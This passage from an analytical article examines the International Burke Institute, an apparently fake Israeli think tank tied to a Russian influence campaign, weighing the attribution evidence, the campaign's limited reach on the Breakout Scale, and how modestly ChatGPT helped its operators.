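Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, found at least three of the council's current and former experts listed on IBI's website, and none of them had heard of IBI. Šlerka asked Radim Polčák, vice-rector of Masaryk University in the Czech city of Brno, who said he had "no idea what this is about". Susan Ariel Aaronson had given Quiroz-Gutierrez a similar answer in August. Two others on IBI's list of experts had died before IBI existed. Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, probably the best-known names on the list, had not commented officially when Šlerka's article appeared in October.

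The list of partners was also unreliable. UNICEF was the first to deny a partnership, but IBI's website kept naming it as a partner. The Insider then contacted the United Nations, UNICEF, UNESCO, the World Bank and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which studies arms and conflict. All five said they had never worked with IBI.

The index used statistics from the World Bank and UNESCO, which anyone can download. IBI may have listed the two organizations as partners because it used their data, but that would not make them partners.

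These checks cover only a small part of a list with hundreds of names, and reporters chose people who were prominent or easy to reach, so the checks cannot show what share of the experts was fictitious. A few people did take part, or at least said so, such as the contributor who called himself an IBI expert in the Jewish Exponent. IBI seems to have had a few real associates and a much longer list of people who knew nothing about it.

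The denials matter to the question of who ran IBI mainly because they rule out the innocent explanation, that a genuine network of scholars had unknowingly attracted some Russian admirers. They are not evidence of a link to Russia, since a vain or dishonest institute anywhere could use famous names to attract attention.

### IBI's reply

IBI answered on 26 August, a day after OpenAI's report, but addressed its statement to Le Monde. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation* reports that IBI "strongly rejects" Le Monde's description of it as a "real-fake Israeli think tank" and the implied link to foreign information operations. IBI described itself as a meeting place for researchers, experts, journalists and authors from different countries and professional traditions. It said it chose to be in Tel Aviv because Israel offers "a natural setting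 for independent thought".

"Real-fake" is a literal translation of the French *vrai-faux*, which describes a counterfeit with something genuine about it, such as a passport that a real official has issued in a false name. The term fits IBI fairly well. IBI was a registered nonprofit, and its answer that it "operates in Israel" may be accurate, but registration does not make its experts real or its work independent.

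Brandt pointed out that the statement carried no person's name and did not address UNICEF's denial. The passages that reporters quoted also contain no explanation of:

- the experts who had never heard of the institute, or the two who were dead
- the articles on its website that carried the wrong author's name
- the accounts that used IBI's name and logo to publish text from operators in Russia

IBI's remarks about other people using its name and about "full source attribution" touch on the last two points but explain neither.

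Some of the other gaps in IBI's reply are excusable because Meta announced its findings a day later and the reporters' main investigations did not appear until October. But Le Monde had already compared IBI to a leaked Russian plan for a think tank, as Šlerka noted. IBI was presumably referring to this comparison when it rejected an implied link, but the quoted passages of its reply do not discuss the plan.

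The statement used the name "The Burke International Institute", although the website had the words in a different order. An Israeli nonprofit registered in July has the same name as the one in the statement, according to VSquare's *Journalist Admits to Receiving Cash to Promote Fake Russian Think Tank* (2026). This suggests that whoever wrote the statement knew the legal organization and didn't merely have the website's password. The clue is weak, because a translator could have changed the word order by accident.

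### A plan for a think tank in Israel

The leaked plan came from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm that the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have sanctioned for influence campaigns. SDA is best known for Doppelganger, a long-running campaign whose operators copy real news websites and fill the copies with invented stories. Meta attributed Doppelganger to SDA in 2022.

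Lyndell and Aronov date SDA's campaign in Israel to early 2023 at the latest. SDA copied the Israeli news site Walla at a slightly altered web address and included an invented quotation from Israel's ambassador to Ukraine. In June 2023 it proposed articles meant to make Israelis doubt American protection. Shomrim's *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos* describes an earlier investigation that found plans to create a new party for immigrants from the former Soviet Union and to stir up unrest among Israel's Arab citizens.

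All of these projects were aimed at Israelis. The think-tank plan was instead meant to reach a Western audience with material that appeared to come from Israel.

Šlerka's newsroom has the whole document, whose title translates as "Project for an NGO / Institute / Think Tank in Israel". According to its metadata, the file was created on 28 December 2024. According to the document, the problem was that Western media and opinion leaders saw no legitimate source behind Russian narratives. The preferred solution was a research center in Israel, founded by Israeli citizens with degrees in political science. The center would send its results to major Western media and publish material that others could cite. The plan also included a marketing strategy.

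VSquare, working with the news site Delfi Estonia and the Israeli outlet Shomrim, reported that in May 2025 an anonymous hacker published screenshots of chats involving Sofia Zakharova, an official in Russia's presidential administration who oversees SDA's propaganda projects. In one chat, someone using the name "Immanuel Kant" sent Zakharova the plan. A timestamp dates the exchange to shortly before 19 January 2025.

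The sender asked for about $80,000 for the first six months, plus around 3 million rubles a month, which VSquare converted to $36,000, for content, living expenses and "work with public opinion leaders". If the monthly payments also ran for six months, the total would have been nearly $300,000. The budget in the chat was a proposal, and nobody has published evidence that Zakharova approved it.

The plan resembles IBI closely:

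| In the plan | At IBI |
|---|---|
| A research center in Israel | A Tel Aviv address and an Israeli nonprofit |
| Founders who are Israeli citizens | An Israeli citizen as the registered founder |
| Research for major Western media | An index and country reports, mostly about foreign affairs |
| Material that others could cite | Articles on the website, and invented papers on research-hosting sites |
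| A marketing strategy | Social media posts, replies, personas and advertisements |

Most of the rows would fit almost any think tank, since think tanks publish research and want it cited. The location and timing are more distinctive. Someone registered IBI's domain on 22 February 2025, 56 days after the date on the file and about five weeks after the chat.

The hacker released the chats in May 2025, so whoever registered the domain in February could not have taken the idea from the published leak. That person either knew of the plan in some other way or independently thought of something very similar, which is possible but seems less likely.

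All of this depends on the files being genuine. Metadata can be wrong or altered, and the source is an anonymous hacker. Several newsrooms have treated the material as authentic, but they may have relied on the same leak, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be.

### Whether SDA ran the institute

News outlets differ widely in how confidently they link IBI to SDA. The Insider listed the creation of IBI among the activities of a Kremlin-linked operation in Israel. VSquare wrote that its partner investigace.cz had tied IBI to SDA. But Šlerka, who wrote the investigace.cz article, said there was no evidence that SDA ran IBI. His newsroom also looked for shared technical infrastructure, such as servers or registrations, and found none.

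Finding no overlap is weak evidence against SDA's involvement. A firm that wanted its think tank to look independent would have good reason to keep it off the servers behind its fake news sites, especially after governments and Meta had studied those sites for years.

VSquare reported a more specific connection. Before OpenAI's report, fake accounts on TikTok, YouTube and X were promoting IBI's website and "studies" and posting interviews with supposed Western opinion leaders. The same interviews appeared on Doppelganger's fake news websites. Shared interviews are better evidence of a connection than a shared idea, because someone had to obtain or copy the recordings.

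The shared interviews still do not prove that one firm ran both campaigns, since anyone can download a video and repost it. Russian influence campaigns also share suppliers. Meta found that Doppelganger and a recent network run by ANO Dialog, an organization founded by Moscow's city government, had outsourced work to the same contractor. If IBI's promoters used that contractor or a similar one, the same interviews could have reached both campaigns without SDA managing the institute.

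Meta attributed the IBI network only to "actors in Russia" and put it in a separate group of case studies from the accounts it linked to SDA. Meta removed several clusters of those SDA-linked accounts, including 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts that posed as local news outlets for readers in the EU and Ukraine. Since Meta named SDA elsewhere in the report, it probably did not find a link between SDA and the IBI network that it considered strong enough. It may also have held some evidence back.

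Groups other than SDA have also used fake research bodies. ANO Dialog, working with a Russian public relations firm, used a fictitious research institute to disguise opinion surveys in Moldova. The campaign used leading questions in the surveys, then advertised the answers as statistics. Another Russian network in Meta's report created pages for invented opinion researchers. Meta linked it to people in Russia, some of whom investigators had previously suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" that closed in 2023.

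This weakens the argument from resemblance, because if several Russian groups invent research institutes, IBI's being an invented one is only weak evidence that SDA ran it. The Israeli location and the dates are the main evidence, and they connect IBI to SDA's plan more directly than to SDA itself. The proposal went to an official in the presidential administration, and she or somebody above her could have given the project to SDA, handed it to another contractor or asked people in Israel to carry it out.

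Somebody who knew of the plan most likely helped to set up IBI. SDA is the obvious candidate, but the public evidence does not establish that it ran the institute or employed the ChatGPT operators. OpenAI did not name SDA, and no published document connects the banned accounts to the firm.

The parody that replaced IBI's website on 22 October adds almost nothing to the case, because The Insider had published its allegations about SDA only hours earlier and the parody may simply have repeated them. According to The Insider, the pages were full of pictures of Ilya Gambashidze, the head of SDA, in underwear, and every post was signed "Rotten Reliable News". The name mocked Recent Reliable News, a pro-Kremlin outlet associated with Doppelganger. Whoever made the parody controlled the website, perhaps as a hacker or a disgruntled colleague.

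### The people in Israel

OpenAI could not determine the role of the people in Israel who may have represented IBI. Reporters later learned more about the institute's presence there, but OpenAI had named nobody, so it is unclear whether OpenAI and the reporters were looking at the same people.

According to VSquare, the nonprofit's registered founder is a Ukrainian-born Israeli citizen who has also lobbied members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. VSquare reported that IBI's founders have close ties to a man whom Estonian authorities suspect of spying for Russia. It says this man has acted as a front for the Russian administration.

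This is the most direct reported link between the Israeli organization and the Russian state, but the man is only a suspect in a criminal case. Close ties to him also do not show that he asked anyone to found an institute, or that the founders knew what he was suspected of.

VSquare also reported that a journalist who spread IBI's material in Israeli media admitted receiving cash for it and later tried to retract the admission. SDA's proposed budget included money for work with opinion leaders, which could cover such a payment, but so could an ordinary publicity budget. Because the source of the cash is unknown, the payment does not establish a link between IBI and Moscow.

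An Israeli founder is consistent with Russian control, because the SDA plan called for one. A local citizen can sign the registration papers, receive mail and meet politicians, so no Russian has to appear. Other operations have used foreigners similarly. Meta described a network in France and Spain that depended on foreign freelancers, who were probably working for Russian individuals to hide where the network came from.

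That leaves several possible roles for the people in Israel. They may have known that they were fronting for a Russian operation, or they may have taken money without asking where it came from. They may also have believed in the project, since many people sincerely think that the EU and NATO weaken their members' independence. Russian operators could also have begun promoting an institute that someone else had founded, although the early date of the SDA plan makes this less likely. The evidence may differ from person to person, and the public evidence does not establish everyone's role.

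The Insider also linked IBI's leaders to other organizations that promoted pro-Russian narratives, and to political activists, rabbis and Knesset members. It cautioned that taking part in these organizations' events does not by itself mean that the politicians and public figures knew of any link to a Kremlin campaign. A Knesset member who met IBI's founder would have met an Israeli citizen who represented a registered Israeli nonprofit.

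## How far the campaign reached and what ChatGPT added

Most of the campaign's posts were meant for strangers online, few of whom seem to have noticed them, though IBI's leaders may have met members of the Knesset.

OpenAI found that typical posts got few views and that IBI's official accounts had few subscribers, but it gave no figures for either. The campaign's Telegram channels had larger followings, of 10,000 to 20,000 each. Meta counted about 200 accounts that followed at least one of the network's Facebook Pages and about 200 that followed at least one of its Instagram accounts. The total is about 400 if no account followed both.

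If the dozen Telegram channels with ChatGPT logos each had a subscriber count within OpenAI's range, together they had 120,000 to 240,000 subscriptions. The number of people would be smaller, because someone who follows three channels counts three times. These subscribers were the campaign's largest known audience, but they had signed up for political commentary and may never have heard of IBI, which the channels mentioned only sometimes.

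### What $6,400 of advertising bought

Meta found that the network had spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertising. The table compares it with three other networks in the same report. The last column shows spending divided by followers, assuming that no account followed both a Page and an Instagram account.

| Network | Advertising | Page followers | Instagram followers | Spending per follower |
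|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBI | $6,400 | 200 | 200 | $16.00 |
| Freelancers in France and Spain, probably working for Russians | $21,400 | 184,200 | 5,400 | $0.11 |
| Russian network aimed at Hungary | $1,400 | 15,200 | None reported | $0.09 |
| Russian network aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | $27,600 | 64,600 | None reported | $0.43 |

IBI's promoters spent at least 37 times as much per follower as any of the other networks. They may have been bad at attracting followers, but the comparison is rough. Advertisers can pay for website clicks instead of followers, which would make sense for a think tank. The other networks also had ways of gaining followers without paying Meta. The one in France and Spain, for example, first ran patriotic advertisements that avoided politics, then added political posts once it had an audience.

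Meta did not publish how many people saw the advertisements. At an illustrative price of $8 per thousand displays, $6,400 would buy 800,000 displays. Advertising could therefore account for most views of the campaign's material on Meta's platforms, though many viewers would have scrolled past in a second. Nobody has said whether ChatGPT wrote any of the advertisements.

### Why followers may not be readers, or real

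Follower counts can overstate readership, because Facebook and Instagram show each user only a selection of posts, and Telegram users can mute a channel and never open it again. The view count that Telegram shows under each channel post is a better guide. A hypothetical channel with 15,000 followers and 300 views per post has far fewer readers than its follower count suggests. OpenAI gave follower counts for the Telegram channels but no view counts.

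Some followers may also be fake. Meta's report describes about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan and left mostly dormant, probably so that they would have some history when used later. It also describes a commercial operation in Israel whose automated accounts commented on the firm's main accounts to make them look popular. The operators called this the "Mother-Child" method.

There is some reason to suspect IBI of something similar. CRC, a research group that studies online influence operations, had investigated IBI, and its paper *An Unsolicited Website Makeover* (2026) lists "inauthentic, coordinated amplification" among the institute's methods. This doesn't prove that anyone bought followers for the Telegram channels, but those channels had far larger audiences than the rest of the campaign, and nobody has published a check of whether their followers were real.

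### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rated the campaign "at the lower end of Category Three" on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, before he joined OpenAI. The scale measures how far an operation's material has spread beyond the accounts that first posted it, because investigators can rarely measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind, especially while it is still running.

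In the scale, a "community" is a group of users who mostly read and respond to each other's posts, such as supporters of one party. "Breakout" happens when material moves from one community to another, or from social media to other media.

| Category | What happens to the material | IBI |
|---|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform | Exceeded, with posts on at least five platforms |
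| Two | It appears on several platforms without breaking out, or breaks out on only one | Met |
| Three | It appears on several platforms and breaks out on more than one | OpenAI's rating, at the lower end |
| Four | Mainstream media outside the operation repeat it | Arguable |
| Five | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | No published example |
| Six | It leads to a policy change or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | No published example |

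Unlike Category Two, Category Three requires that real users outside the campaign picked up the material. Being on many platforms isn't enough, since anyone can open five accounts in an afternoon. OpenAI described Category Three as "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences", but did not say what the indications were in this case. The most likely candidate is the Telegram followers. If most of them turned out to be fake, the rating would probably drop to Two.

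Even so, the rating was higher than any in OpenAI's first report on the subject, in May 2024, when the company rated none of the five operations above Two.

The scale tracks how material spreads and indicates little about how many people see it. An operation could stay in Category Two even if three million people saw its post on X, while one credulous article in a small newspaper could put it in Category Four. A handful of articles are therefore unusually important to IBI's rating.

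### IBI in newspapers, blogs and academic texts

In October, Šlerka reported that the index and several of IBI's studies had reached "reputable media outlets and academic texts". If that is right, some of the material had spread beyond social media, and OpenAI's rating may have been too low.

The strongest evidence for a higher rating is the opinion piece in the Jewish Exponent, a long-established Philadelphia newspaper. It announced IBI's forthcoming ranking to readers who had no reason to doubt the institute. But its author was a self-described IBI expert, so the piece was publicity that the paper agreed to print. Coverage by a reporter who found the index independently and treated it as genuine would be clearer evidence of breakout. OpenAI knew that people in Israel might have submitted articles on IBI's behalf, and may have decided that such submissions did not count.

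Foreign Policy Blogs published several articles that cited the index or used its ideas. It is a blog network, separate from the similarly named magazine *Foreign Policy*, and a doubtful example of mainstream media. IBI could still cite the articles, and a reader who searched for the index early in 2026 would have found praise that appeared independent.

The easiest academic example to find is *The Sovereignty Gap*, a preprint on the American Political Science Association's server that discusses the index. Preprints appear before peer review, so it does not show that other scholars had examined and accepted the index. The Breakout Scale has no separate category for scholarship.

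Other appearances are weaker evidence of a breakout into mainstream media. The contributor's article in International Business Times came out after OpenAI's announcement, so it could not have affected the August rating, but it shows that exposure did not immediately end the index's circulation. If the journalist's original admission was true, they were paid cash to spread IBI's material in Israeli media. Šlerka also found IBI's content on websites that imitated magazines such as *Forbes* and *Rolling Stone*. A careless reader or researcher counting mentions could mistake these for coverage in the real magazines.

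On this evidence, placing the campaign at the bottom of Category Four would be as defensible as placing it at the bottom of Category Three. The choice depends mostly on whether an opinion piece by one of the institute's own people counts. The campaign would clearly belong in Category Four if a well-known newspaper reported the index as a genuine finding, and in Category Five if a minister quoted it in a speech. Even then, the campaign might have few readers.

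None of these articles is known to have come from ChatGPT, though OpenAI ruled that out only for IBI's own site.

### Readers who never visit the site

The campaign may also have reached people through AI-generated answers, an audience that follower counts don't measure. CRC wrote that after hackers turned IBI's site into the underwear parody, every "AI summary pointing to IBI led to a joke", as did links from other sites and syndicated articles. The remark implies that AI systems were citing the institute in their answers, though how often is unclear. Few organizations rank countries by "sovereignty", so a chatbot that searches the web for such a ranking might well find IBI's.

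On 23 October, a group that calls itself Rotten Reliable News claimed responsibility for the hack. IBI had its website back about a week after the attack, so the links work again, and it was publishing new posts by 2 November, according to CRC. It also recovered its main Telegram channel. By then the institute had a named director, who called the hack a crime and said that IBI had reported it to the authorities.

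OpenAI argued in August that the campaign mattered less for the audience it had reached than for its infrastructure, which the operators could expand later. The quick recovery partly supports that argument. But anyone who looks up IBI now will find several investigations of it, and a think tank that depends on a respectable name cannot easily replace that name. The operators would probably find it easier to start another institute than to make this one credible.

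### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT's most obvious benefit to the posts was fluent English, though no one has measured how much better they were than what the operators could have written themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who also used ChatGPT for messages that might look less obviously foreign. But fluent English helps an advertisement only modestly when few people see it.

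The gain in speed is easier to quantify, though only with hypothetical numbers. If an operator published 40 replies a day on Substack and ChatGPT saved five minutes on each, the operator would save more than three hours, or nearly half a working day. That would help whoever pays the operator, but the replies would still have to attract followers, and IBI's accounts had few.

ChatGPT also helped with languages, but OpenAI named only English and German for the posts. Brandt's point about promotion in several languages may therefore describe the whole campaign better than ChatGPT's role in it.

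Cheap logos make it easier to abandon a channel and try another, but a new logo does not bring subscribers with it.

An AI tool may also have helped build the website. CRC reported that the hackers called it a "dirty vibe coded site". "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write the code, often with little checking. The remark is weak evidence that AI was used, because the hackers were mocking their victim, and it is no evidence of ChatGPT, because they didn't name a tool. They also said they got in through a basic flaw in how the site handled user accounts. The operators lost control of the site, their main asset, for about a week. If an AI did write the site, it may have saved them some money on developers but also introduced the flaw.

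Most of these benefits make material easier to produce. In 2024, in remarks that Michigan Public published, Nimmo said AI could increase the volume of content and improve translations, but without a credible way to put that content in front of people, "you're going to struggle". IBI's results two years later fit that description well.

### A supporting tool, an accelerant or a standard part of the kit

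OpenAI described the role of AI as "a supporting tool". That is hard to dispute in this case, but outsiders cannot check how much the tool helped without a count of posts.

Brandt took a somewhat stronger view, writing that AI was "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign information operations because it lets them produce targeted content at scale and makes them harder to attribute. Her point about attribution holds for a reader who has only the finished post, but it is less convincing for the whole case, since the operators' use of ChatGPT gave OpenAI the records that led to Russia.

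It is difficult to say whether AI sped up this campaign. IBI began publishing long after AI tools became common, so there is no earlier period without them to use as a comparison.

Meta, which looked at more cases, identified some form of generative AI in every influence network described in its August report. Uses ranged from profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. Meta considered this a marked change from a year earlier. The Israeli firm had connected an AI service directly to its accounts to generate comments in bulk. OpenAI described nothing so advanced among IBI's promoters, who seem to have manually requested posts and replies.

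If all the networks used AI, its use alone cannot explain why only some found an audience. The Israeli network had about 248,000 followers on Instagram and the IBI network about 200. The Israeli firm may have used AI better, had more staff, or bought more of its followers.

Meta also maintained that its behavioral detection methods still work. The IBI case is better evidence that companies should share what they know, because Meta found the network after reviewing information from OpenAI, by which time the operators had already spent their $6,400. Behavioral methods may well have identified the individual accounts once Meta knew what to look for, but they do not appear to be how Meta first learned of the network.

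### A measured case: DCWeekly

Researchers have been able to compare another Russia-linked operation before and after it started using an OpenAI model. DCWeekly was a website that posed as a Washington news outlet. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other publications with light changes. It then began using the model to rewrite them, and sometimes published the instructions to the model along with the article.

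In *Generative propaganda*, a study in PNAS Nexus, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used those slips to help date the site's adoption of AI. They found that the site published more articles afterward and covered a wider range of subjects. To test whether quality had fallen as output grew, they ran a survey experiment in which people read articles from both periods. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the older ones.

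Comparing one site over time cannot rule out other causes. The owners could have hired more people or found more money in the same month, and the news changed sharply when war broke out in Gaza that October. The survey partly addresses this problem because it tested the articles directly, but articles from different months also differ in subject.

The finding about volume probably applies to IBI's promotional posts, which are shorter and easier to generate than news articles. The finding about persuasion is harder to apply, because a post that asks people to follow a channel has a different purpose from an article that accuses a politician of corruption. The study also measured persuasion among survey respondents, who are paid to read text they might otherwise ignore, while IBI struggled to attract readers in the first place.

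DCWeekly sometimes solved that problem. In late 2023 it published a false story that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought two luxury yachts, and the BBC reported at the time that members of the US Congress had repeated it. That puts the story in Category Five on the Breakout Scale. It had started with a video on an obscure YouTube channel, and pro-Russian accounts with large followings spread it. AI helped fill the website with enough ordinary news to look real, but the story reached Congress because people with audiences shared it.

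In 2026, IBI was still copying other people's articles almost unchanged, a practice DCWeekly had stopped in 2023. That is why OpenAI could match 34 of IBI's articles to their originals.

### "Fish Food", "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

Three other operations OpenAI reported in 2026 also suggest that access to real people and outlets matters more than the amount of text an operation gets from ChatGPT.

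In February, OpenAI described activity connected to Rybar under the name "Fish Food." Rybar's main Telegram channel has more than a million subscribers, gained largely through its coverage of the war in Ukraine, so the operation already had readers for the material it drafted and translated with ChatGPT. IBI's promoters used ChatGPT for much the same work but had almost no readers.

CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reported that the operators of "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation, used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real media outlets published under the names of invented journalists. ChatGPT may have contributed more to reach here than in the IBI campaign, because a well-written pitch can persuade an editor to publish an article to the outlet's existing audience. Publication in real outlets also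 seems to meet the test for Category Four, and IBI's single opinion piece in Philadelphia is small by comparison.

The most useful comparison is with "Dark Clark", the Russian operation in Latin America. Like IBI, it had a fake research body, the Social Research Center, which the operators appear to have controlled through an invented woman named Mia Clark. It also employed real local staff who did not know they worked for a Russian group, which IBI is not known to have done. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, and that it was the first operation at that level the company had disrupted.

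In most cases, OpenAI did not see the "Dark Clark" operators using its models to create campaign material. That operation, which had the highest rating, therefore used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports. The IBI operators used it for their posts, and their campaign stayed near the bottom of Category Three. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they are evidence against the idea that generated content made these campaigns effective.

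Claims about "Dark Clark" also call for caution. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, wrote that Dark Clark's operatives impersonated officials, tricked schools into holding events useful for propaganda against Ukraine, and planted false stories in legitimate media. Some of this comes from the operators' own reports to superiors, which they had reason to exaggerate. Bot Mutiny, for instance, reported that the operators claimed to have used a fake official email address in May 2026.

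### Was IBI unusually elaborate?

OpenAI said in August that the IBI campaign was the most elaborate Russia-linked operation it had disrupted. Six weeks later it announced "Dark Clark", which it called the "most complex", according to a CNA headline. The August statement may still have been correct, since it covered only operations OpenAI had disrupted by then. But "Dark Clark" was apparently active in May, three months before that statement, so IBI was probably not the most elaborate Russian operation using ChatGPT even at the time.

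Whether IBI or "Dark Clark" was more elaborate depends on the measure. IBI had the larger façade, with its ranking of nearly 200 countries and its list of hundreds of experts. Much of that took little work, because someone could copy an article or add a famous name, such as Noam Chomsky's, to a web page in minutes. "Dark Clark" had employees, who need wages, instructions and a plausible boss, and deceiving them for months must have taken more work.

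Earlier Russian operations had run false news outlets without ChatGPT. In 2020, Facebook removed accounts connected to PeaceData, a false news site set up by people linked to the Internet Research Agency. Its editors were invented and had AI-generated faces, but they recruited real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were writing for. People wrote most of the articles. ChatGPT, released two years later, could have saved PeaceData some of the freelancers' fees, but it could not have supplied their contacts or reputations. The International Burke Institute tried to get those by using the names of scholars who had never heard of it.
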